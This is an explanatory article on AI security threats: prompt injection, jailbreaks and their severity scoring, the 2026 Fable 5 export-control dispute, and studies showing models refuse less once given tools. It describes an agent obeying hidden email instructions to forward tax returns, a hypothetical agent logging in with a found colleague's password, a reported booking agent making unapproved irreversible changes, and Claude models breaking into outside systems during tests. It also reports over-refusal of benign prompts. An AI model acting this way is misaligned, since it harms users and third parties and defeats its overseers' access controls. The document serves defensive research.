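# AI agent data theft and guardrail bypass as security threats distinct from harmful advice

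## Assistants, agents and four kinds of threat

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as reading mail, running code or calling online services on someone's behalf. An AI assistant answers a user in text or images and takes no action in other systems. Both usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An assistant's answer can be offensive or dangerous, but a person would have to act on it to break into a system, whereas an agent can send a private file to a stranger by itself.

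These systems pose four kinds of threat. A harmful output is content from a model that is dangerous or offensive in itself or helps a person do harm. Data theft moves data to someone who has no right to it. Rogue agent behaviour is harmful or unauthorised action that no user or attacker asked for. Compute hijacking is the use of computing power, or of paid access to AI models, without the owner's permission. Guardrail bypass, another term used in AI security, means getting past a measure that keeps an AI system within limits. It is more a way of doing harm than a kind of harm, and it can be part of any of the four threats.

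### How an agent works

Governments draw the line between assistants and agents in roughly the same place. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, says agents carry out goal-directed actions over time "rather than simply providing advice or outputs". *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", the ordinary code around the model that equips it with tools. The same model can therefore be an assistant in one product and an agent in another.

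NIST's request covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots and programs that look up documents before answering, unless they act autonomously. It is unclear whether a system that browses and reads but changes nothing counts as an agent. For security purposes it is safer to count it as one, because requesting a page can send data out. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to visit a web address that contains secret data.

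Take an agent with access to three things: its user's mailbox, a web browser, and a cloud account, meaning an account with a company that rents out computers and AI models and bills by use. The user comes back from holiday and asks it to clear her backlog of email. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the cycle that follows for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a mailbox agent can run on the same one:

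1. The software takes the user's request as input and joins it to the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and some details of the setting. All of this forms one long text, the prompt.
2. The model receives the prompt and works out what to do. It produces either a final reply or a request for a tool, for instance a search for unanswered messages.
3. The surrounding software carries out the tool call, since the model itself produces only text. It does so with whatever permissions the user gave it.
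4. The software adds the result to the end of the prompt. Here that is the text of forty unanswered emails.
5. The model receives the longer prompt and chooses the next step, perhaps a draft reply to the first email. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user and asks for no further tool.

A single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and as Bolin points out, the agent's output is "not limited to the assistant message". Codex's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and the mailbox agent's is the emails it has sent. A user who reads only the closing line, "I have cleared your backlog", sees very little of what the agent did.

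### Prompt injection

Outsiders get in at the fourth step, when text a stranger wrote in an email enters the same prompt as the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) distinguishes the attack by its third party, who is neither the user nor the AI and who misleads the model through the content it takes in.

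The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is misleading. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can mark text as data and the engine will never run it. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, nothing in how the model is built marks that line as data.

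Developers train models to give less weight to such lines, which makes injections less likely to succeed but does not create a boundary. David C thinks there may never be a complete cure. He prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them on their behalf. Designers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can then do. Díaz and colleagues also warn that an agent that stores an injected instruction in its memory, say as a "fact" from a document it summarised, may act on it in a later, unrelated task.

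### What computer security protects

Most of computer security's older vocabulary for harm also applies to agents. Computer security protects three properties of information and the systems that hold it. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. A stranger who reads the user's mail breaches confidentiality, one who changes the bank details on an invoice breaches integrity, and one who locks the user out of the mailbox breaches availability.

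The same statute lists unauthorised "use", along with access, disclosure and destruction, among the things information security guards against. Including "use" helps cover stolen computing power, which fits the three properties rather badly because a thief can run programs on someone else's account without reading, changing or blocking anything that belongs to the owner.

All of this depends on who is allowed to do what. NIST's *authorization*, an entry in the institute's security glossary, first defines the term as a right or permission to access a system resource. Authentication is a separate, earlier step. IEEE's *Authorization*, a reference page from the engineers' association, explains that authentication establishes who is making a request and authorisation determines what that party may do. A correct password only authenticates the user, much as someone who has copied a house key can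 open the door but still has no right to be inside.

A vulnerability, as distinct from abuse or an incident, is a flaw in a system that lets someone break its security rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern an international public catalogue of such flaws, define it as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The rules generally do not count the ability to evade an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability in itself. On that reading, an attacker who rewords an injection until a filter misses it has not necessarily found a vulnerability in the filter.

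An abuse does not require a flaw. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* gives the example of a social network that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. A spammer can upload millions of addresses to build a list of targets. The feature works as designed, and the remedy is a quota on lookups.

An incident is something that has happened or is about to happen. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence, such as an attempt to log in. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. The paper uses the statutory definition of an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law, security policy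 or rules of acceptable use. A vulnerability can therefore exist in a product for years without an incident. A fraudster who tricks someone out of a password can also cause an incident on a system with no technical flaw.

### Four things that can go wrong with one agent

Return to the agent with the mailbox, the browser and the cloud account.

In the first variation, the user asks how to break into her neighbour's email account, and the agent tells her. It uses no tools, so it is working as an assistant while it answers. Her own systems are unharmed. The neighbour's account is in danger only if she follows the advice, and until she tries, there is arguably no incident.

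In the second, the agent opens a message from a stranger while clearing the user's email backlog. Hidden text in the message directs it to forward the user's tax returns to an outside address, and it does. OpenAI uses almost the same example, with bank statements in place of tax returns. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* also includes an injection against ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. The case is awkward because the user did authorise the agent to read her mail and to send mail. An attacker with no permissions can therefore use hers, and each step passes a permission check on its own.

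The third variation has no attacker. One of the emails asks about a contract in a folder that a client has closed to the agent. The agent tries to open the folder and is refused. It then finds a colleague's password in an old message, logs in with it and reads the file. The client's server has authenticated the login as the colleague's, although nobody has authorised the agent to use it. This violates the client's security policy, so it is an incident even if the agent reads only one page and passes nothing on. NIST has a separate heading, apart from injection and other attacks, for the risk that a model nobody has compromised may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability.

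The press reported a milder case of the same sort in August 2026. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an agent made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permits. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had wanted a booking but had not approved this way of getting one.

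In the last variation, a thief steals the key to the user's cloud account, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. He uses it to run AI models, and the cloud company bills the user. Her agent isn't involved, and the thief may never look at her mail. He may not need a flaw in the cloud company's software, because the service is designed to accept a valid key.

| Variation | Who intends the harm | Who carries it out | What is lost | Which safeguard should have stopped it |
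|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on breaking into a neighbour's account (harmful output) | The user | The user, if she acts on the advice | Nothing yet; later, the confidentiality of the neighbour's mail | A content safeguard: a trained refusal, or a filter on requests and answers |
| Tax returns forwarded to a stranger (data theft) | The author of the email | The agent, with the user's permissions | Confidentiality of the tax returns | An access control: a check outside the model that holds such mail until the user approves it |
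| Closed files opened with a found password (rogue agent behaviour) | Nobody | The agent | Confidentiality of the client's files, and their integrity if the agent edits them | An access control: credentials of the agent's own, and no other password within its reach |
| Models run on a stolen key (compute hijacking) | The thief | The thief, on the cloud company's machines | Money and computing capacity; availability too, if he uses up the account's quota | An access control: safe storage of the key, limits on what it opens, a cap on spending |

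The last column is the most open to argument. Its entries for the two middle rows follow common advice. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* recommends that an agent have its own identity with narrowly limited credentials, and that a person confirm actions with serious consequences. Díaz and colleagues describe a "policy engine", software outside the model that inspects each tool call before it takes effect. It might block any purchase over $500, or stop mail to outsiders when the agent has just processed something from a suspicious source. They concede that fixed rules handle context poorly. For example, an agent that reads a document and then emails someone about it may be doing what the user wants or sending data to a thief.

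Under a stricter rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model handling a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. This would protect the tax returns but make the agent much less useful for clearing a backlog.

### Why one event can fall under several headings

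The table gives each variation one category, but real cases can fit more than one because the categories describe different things. "Harmful output" describes what the model produced. "Data theft" and "compute hijacking" describe what somebody lost. "Rogue agent behaviour" is about fault, and applies when neither a user nor an attacker requested the action. If the agent in the third variation attached the client's contract to its reply to an outsider, the behaviour would still be rogue, but confidential data would also have gone to someone with no right to it.

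Differing definitions add to the overlap. Díaz and colleagues use "rogue actions" for any unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour by an agent, and they name prompt injection as a key cause. By that definition, forwarding the tax returns is both a rogue action and a disclosure of sensitive data. Under the narrower definition, which excludes actions an attacker asked for, only the case of the found password qualifies.

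A single email can also lead to several threats in turn. The hidden instruction could ask for the cloud key that the user once emailed to herself, instead of the tax returns. If the agent sends the key, that is data theft. If the thief then runs models on her account, that is compute hijacking, and if he has them write fraudulent messages to her clients, those messages are harmful outputs. The developer of the mail agent has to deal with the injection, the user has to cancel the key and dispute the bill, and the company behind the models has to find out why they wrote the messages.

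## Harmful advice from an assistant

An assistant's output can cause harm in three different ways. The assistant might tell a user how to break into her neighbour's email, tell a parent to give a small child an adult's dose of paracetamol, or write a racist joke for a teenager who asks for one.

An assistant can harm its user by giving bad medical advice or encouraging suicide. The user usually isn't trying to harm others or bypass a safeguard. Refusing to answer may not help, since a curt refusal can leave a person in crisis worse off than a kind reply with a helpline number.

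Other outputs, such as racist jokes and other hate speech, are objectionable in themselves, even if they contain no false claims or dangerous instructions. But whether such material is acceptable depends heavily on the setting. A historian may need a translation of a propaganda leaflet that a bank would never want its customer service assistant to produce.

The third type helps a person harm others, for instance with instructions for a chemical weapon or a program for breaking into a hospital's network. The danger here depends heavily on whether the advice is accurate enough to work and on what the person already knows. This is the only type that has much to do with computer security.

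Published tests rarely cover all three types evenly. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) under six headings: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It has no heading for self-harm or medical advice, so a good result is weak evidence that a model is safe for a vulnerable reader.

### How developers measure and reduce it

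A developer draws up hazard categories, writes test prompts for each, runs them through the model and grades the answers. The simplest result is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that evaluators also check whether the model offers a safe alternative or gives an answer that could help someone do harm.

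MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, first gives a model 1,200 prompts in twelve categories, worded plainly as if by a user who isn't trying to trick it. It then tests the model again with jailbreaks, inputs a user gives a model to make it produce what its content safeguards should block. None of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as in normal use. MLCommons calls this drop in performance the "resilience gap". Kumari reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests using a single prompt can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

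Another flaw of refusal rates is that a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. *FORTRESS* (2025) accounts for this by pairing each of its 500 harmful prompts with a benign version. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and crime, and each comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, had a low average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 but refused the benign versions more often than any other model tested.

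Developers reduce harmful output by training models to refuse and by placing filters around them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. These are "classifiers", smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block the model's response when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Kumari's *Explained* cites a test of an Anthropic system with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which such filters reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

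Hacking is a hard subject for filters because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Anthropic sorts requests about it into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. Professional testers do this every day with the owner's permission, but Fable 5's filters should block it until Anthropic has better ways of telling who is asking.
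- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. The filters let many of these requests through and block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging or installing security updates, which the filters should allow.

The blocking in the third group is deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that if a filter slightly misjudges a request and lets it through, the request is still far from dangerous. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also disrupts legitimate work. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, gives a first-hand example, in which a filter switched the user to a weaker model while he was using Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks.

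### A current evaluation

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. Two of its benchmarks, each covering 54 models, measure how well safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan tests each model with single-message and multi-message jailbreaks, drawing on attacks from public competitions. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The score is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt.

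Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, scored 5.7% on the chemical benchmark and 6.2% on the biological one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released a day earlier, scored 1.4% on the chemical benchmark. These are low rates for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one in twenty would break Neon's chemical safeguards about 69% of the time (1 − 0.943²⁰) and Astra's about 25% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that firmly refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, and the developer may close the account. Even so, the fourfold difference between the two models' chemical scores matters more than such low percentages make it seem.

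Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and has full editorial control over them. It also sells private evaluations to AI labs, so it isn't fully independent of them.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI instead measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price is easier to interpret than a break rate because it already allows for repeated attempts. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. Getting that help cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. These results date from July 2026, and newer models have since replaced some of the four.

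Neither figure says how much the attacker gains from the answer. A safeguard can break and release something that is in every chemistry textbook.

### Counterfactual uplift

Uplift is how much an answer adds to what a person could have done without it. One way to express it is as the chance that someone succeeds with the model's help, minus the chance that the same person succeeds without it but with everything else available, including search engines, books, ordinary hacking tools and other AI models.

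In the earlier example, suppose the user has a 10% chance of getting into her neighbour's email after an evening of searching the web. If the assistant repeats the advice she would have found, she saves an evening but her chance is still 10%, so the uplift is close to zero. If the assistant finds an unknown flaw in the email provider's software and her chance rises to 60%, the uplift is 50 percentage points. A grader who only counts refusals would record one failure in each case.

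*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder on which every would-be attacker starts with some rungs in place, AI adds others, and some may still be missing. An answer that explains a step in making a poison may therefore help a chemist who lacked only that step a great deal, but be of little use to someone who can't get the ingredients. Because the uplift from an answer depends on who receives it, a developer has to decide which people it is worried about.

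Uplift over other models is a sensible way to judge one more leak when the information is already out, but it is a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole has made an attack easier. Suppose five companies each sell a model that will explain the same dangerous technique. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because a customer could go to the other four, but together they have added a good deal.

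Uplift also matters much less for the other two types of harmful output. Nobody would excuse an assistant for encouraging a suicidal user just because some website does the same.

### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 the US government treated a model's output as a national security matter, and the dispute that followed was largely about uplift. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

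Three days later the Commerce Department put both under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the order came after officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards. The finding had actually come from Amazon. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that it reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

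The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the two models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it blocked everyone.

There is a good argument for treating exploit code from an assistant as a security matter. Someone with working exploit code may need only to run it, whereas someone with a recipe for a chemical weapon still needs ingredients, equipment and practice. Fewer steps separate advice from an attack in hacking than in almost any other field, and a model that finds flaws quickly could supply many attackers at once. On this view, a government shouldn't have to wait for a break-in to act, especially in the first week of a model's release, when nobody yet knows how far a new jailbreak will reach.

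Anthropic replied that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its first statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, it said the technique amounted to "asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws" and called the flaws minor and previously known. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The request fell within Fable 5's safety margin, which covers requests that the model blocks only out of caution.

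If those tests are right, the uplift from the Amazon examples was about zero. But Anthropic was testing its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. The same technique might have got more out of Fable 5 on harder code, where a stronger model would outperform Haiku. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. The government gave Anthropic no specific explanation of its concerns when it issued the order, so outsiders have little to check Anthropic's account against.

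Both sides could be partly right, because the safeguard did fail. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that the filter would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

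The government lifted its export controls in stages, first clearing Mythos 5 for a group that Fortune (2026) put at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

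Export controls were an odd tool for the purpose. As Reddie points out, the model stays in the United States while customers around the world use it over the internet, which makes it hard to say what the company exports. The worry in the Fable 5 case was about the model's answers, but the order cut off every use of the model, including the great majority that had nothing to do with hacking.

### Scoring a jailbreak

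On the day the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers would know which to fix first and governments would know when to act. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A fuller draft followed in early July, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical); the letters stand for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic sets them out, an assessor scores four criteria:

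1. Capability gain, which is uplift under another name. The top score goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the good ones.
2. Breadth, the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
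3. Ease of weaponisation, the effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. This is about skill in handling language models, whereas capability gain is about skill in hacking.
4. Discoverability, how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The assessor may also use judgement to raise the final level, for instance if the model has produced a serious new flaw in widely used software, but may never lower it.

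In one invented case, someone on a popular forum posts a sentence that makes a model answer any question about hacking, on the first try. The answers describe old flaws that every free scanning tool already detects. In a second invented case, a researcher spends three months on a method that works about one time in thirty and reports it only to the developer. When it works, the model finds several kinds of unknown flaws in widely used email software and writes exploits that would take an expert weeks.

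| Criterion | Forum sentence | Researcher's method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: free tools do the same | Highest: expert-level work with severe consequences |
| Breadth | High: any question about hacking | Moderate: several kinds of flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | High: one message, first try | Low: skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Full marks: already public | Zero: confidential |
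| Result | CJS-0 | A middling sum, which the assessor can raise |

The forum sentence would look much worse in a newspaper and scores higher on three of the four criteria, but it still rates at the bottom of the scale. The researcher's method would rate higher if she published it. It could also drop to CJS-0 in a year or two, once free models can find the same flaws. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as severe, but one that finds it today gains the attacker nothing because every scanner looks for it.

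By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would presumably also be CJS-0. Anthropic had just based its defence on the same criterion that can end the scoring at once. That is a reason to want someone else to do the scoring, even if the criterion is a good one. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that when researchers report jailbreaks, AI labs dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee to act. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release.

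The proposal has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The Forum released version 1.0 of a framework in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams use for software flaws. The framework keeps the proposal's four criteria with small changes. Kumari lists them as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, and defines scope as how "broad or powerful" the unlocked capability is. If assessors read it that way, they could count a jailbreak's power twice, under both gain and scope. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, so the wording may change.

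Resilient Cyber had already objected to Anthropic's draft, arguing that companies shouldn't own the scale used to grade their own models. It would prefer an independent standards group to be in charge, and the move to an industry forum doesn't meet that objection. It also criticized the four criteria for leaving out where the model is running, so the same jailbreak would get the same score in a chatbot that answers customers' questions and in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

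## Why an agent's action differs from advice

Resilient Cyber's objection assumes that a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems is a different problem from a jailbroken chatbot. The argument for treating the two separately runs as follows:

1. Advice does harm only if a person later acts on it, whereas an agent's action can itself be the harm.
2. Theft breaks someone's rights over data or systems. Advice usually breaks nobody's.
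3. Different measures work. Filters on text reduce bad advice, while permissions, credentials and limits on outgoing traffic stop bad actions.
4. The two therefore need separate tests, separate owners and separate responses.

The first three premises all have exceptions. The call for separate tests has the best evidence, because researchers have repeatedly checked whether a model that refuses a request in chat will also refuse to carry it out, and often it won't.

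### Harm that waits for a person

*Agents of Chaos*, a study that ran for three weeks in February 2026, notes that agents "do not merely describe actions, they perform them". A user who learns how to break into her neighbour's email may lose interest or fail before she does any harm, and the email provider may notice her attempts. When an agent forwards her tax returns to a stranger, the harm is immediate. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) point out in *Mind the GAP* that people can filter or ignore harmful text, whereas a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs.

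Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. These were break-ins whether or not anyone read the models' output.

The distinction between action and advice is hardest to defend when the advice is about weapons. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Few people would say a developer should wait for that to happen, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with extra biological safeguards. If some advice is bad enough to block in advance, the fact that a person must still act on it may seem like a technicality.

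But this point is about risk, whereas the premise is about harm. A leaked weapon recipe is dangerous even before anyone uses it. Uplift is a sensible measure of that danger, but it makes little sense for a theft, because the owner has lost control of her data even if the thief could have got it another way. Severity is therefore the wrong way to distinguish advice from theft, since weapons advice may be worse than most thefts.

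Advice that helps someone harm others does damage only if that person acts on it, whereas an agent's action can do damage without anyone else acting. This distinction doesn't cover all advice, because an assistant that encourages a suicidal user can hurt that user directly. Some actions also do no damage at first, such as when an agent saves a password in an unprotected file and nobody has found it yet.

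### Rights over data and systems

Information security depends on authorisation, which requires someone entitled to refuse. An agent that forwards the tax returns overrides that person's decision, whereas explaining how phishing works doesn't override anyone's, and a fraud investigator and a fraudster may both have asked for the explanation.

After an agent steals data, the company can warn the victim, who can change her passwords or claim compensation, whereas there is usually nobody to notify after an assistant explains how to make a poison.

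The premise is harder to apply to program code, because code is text that a computer can run. A model that writes a program for encrypting a hospital's files has arguably made a weapon, and some laws treat such programs that way. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes it an offence to make or supply a program intended for use in a computer crime, even if nobody runs it.

It still hasn't violated anyone's rights over a system. The same Act treats breaking into a computer as a separate offence, which would make little sense if making the tool and using it were the same wrong. Execution is also a useful marker in practice, because someone or something has to run the program on a particular machine with particular permissions, and logs often record who or what did.

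Telling someone a secret is a more awkward exception, which the word "usually" in the premise allows for. It is speech, but it can also breach another person's right over the information.

### Filters and locks

An access control can limit an agent's actions by checking only whether a given program, with a given credential, may do a given thing. An agent that can send mail only to colleagues can't forward tax returns to a stranger, even if the stranger's message has completely fooled the model. Access controls can't block harmful advice in the same way, because a recipe for poison reaches the user through the same channel as a recipe for soup, so a content safeguard has to judge what the text means.

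Cartagena and Teixeira tested a lock of this kind on six models, using mock tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. In some runs, software between the model and the tools blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the lock as without it, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about ten percentage points. But the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then repeated personal data in its reply fell for all six models, by between 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 points for GLM-4.7.

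Filters can block actions as well as advice, so the defences against the two overlap. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now runs by default with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls and others that check tool results for injected instructions. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety check that judges each request before the agent may use any tool. Across four models, the check raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and cut the success rate of prompt injections from 25.6% to 2.5%.

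That is a big gain from a check that only reads text, but it still leaves about three in ten harmful requests without a refusal. A filter on tool calls, like a filter on chat, depends on inferring intent. An agent with no credential for the payroll database can't read it even if that inference is wrong. Filters can help with both actions and advice, but access controls do very little about advice unless they restrict who may use the model at all, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1.

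Access controls can miss a theft made up of steps that each look harmless. The agent that forwarded the tax returns, for instance, had permission both to read mail and to send it. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%. Their own benchmark judges calls one at a time, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

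Advice can also arrive in harmless pieces, which the attacker can combine on their own computer, where the defender has no controls. Anthropic describes ten sessions in which outside testers asked Fable 5.1 for generic components without revealing what they were for. Four led to a working exploit, each time with a weaker second model supplying the critical parts. An agent's actions are easier to defend against because stolen data has to leave by some route, and a control on that route can stop it even if the defender doesn't understand the earlier steps.

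### Does refusal in chat carry over to action?

Two sets of tests from 2024 gave early signs that one trained habit doesn't govern both what a model says and what it does, so developers can't test refusal in chat and trust the result for agents. In the first, described in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o in chat, but 74% of the time when given directly to a browser agent built on the same model. A combination of attacks raised the agent's rate to 100%. The second was *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues with 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, or 440 tasks counting variants. Mistral Large 2 got a harm score of 82.2% on it without any jailbreak.

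Those models are long out of date, but *AgentHarm*'s tasks are still in use. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave the tasks to eight open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, in versions ranging from plain chat to an explicit order to call a tool, to see where refusal weakened. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that cast the model as an agent made little difference. Showing the models the relevant tools lowered refusal in all eight, even when the instructions told them to answer in ordinary prose. With the usual agent prompt, showing the tools accounted for between 35% and 88% of the total fall in refusal.

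Pan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the format of the tool descriptions, which agents normally receive as structured data with brackets and labelled fields. They measured how well a model's internal state separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the score fell from 0.927 in chat to 0.740 with the full agent prompt, then rose to 0.885 when they rewrote the tool descriptions as plain text. Length didn't explain the drop, because adding the same amount of unrelated text to the chat prompt had little effect.

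*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a 2026 conference paper, covers 1,040 matched pairs of prompts in 13 categories of harm and includes one closed-weight commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows some of its results beside those of the other two studies.

| Study | Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 3% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
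| Rodríguez and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% |
| *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* | gpt-oss-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* | DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

Every model refused less often with tools, but the size of the drop varied widely. The two rows for gpt-oss-20b also show how much the rates depend on the set of requests, so none of them is a fixed property of a model. The refusal rates of the four models from Rodríguez and colleagues are within about six points of each other in chat but about seventy points apart with tools, so a buyer who compared only their chat scores would learn almost nothing about which one to trust with a mailbox.

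Some of the gap may come from how Rodríguez and colleagues measured it. They had an AI grader judge the chat answers but only checked the agent's output for the relevant tool calls, and they switched off extended reasoning where they could. They concede that differences in wording might also explain part of the drop.

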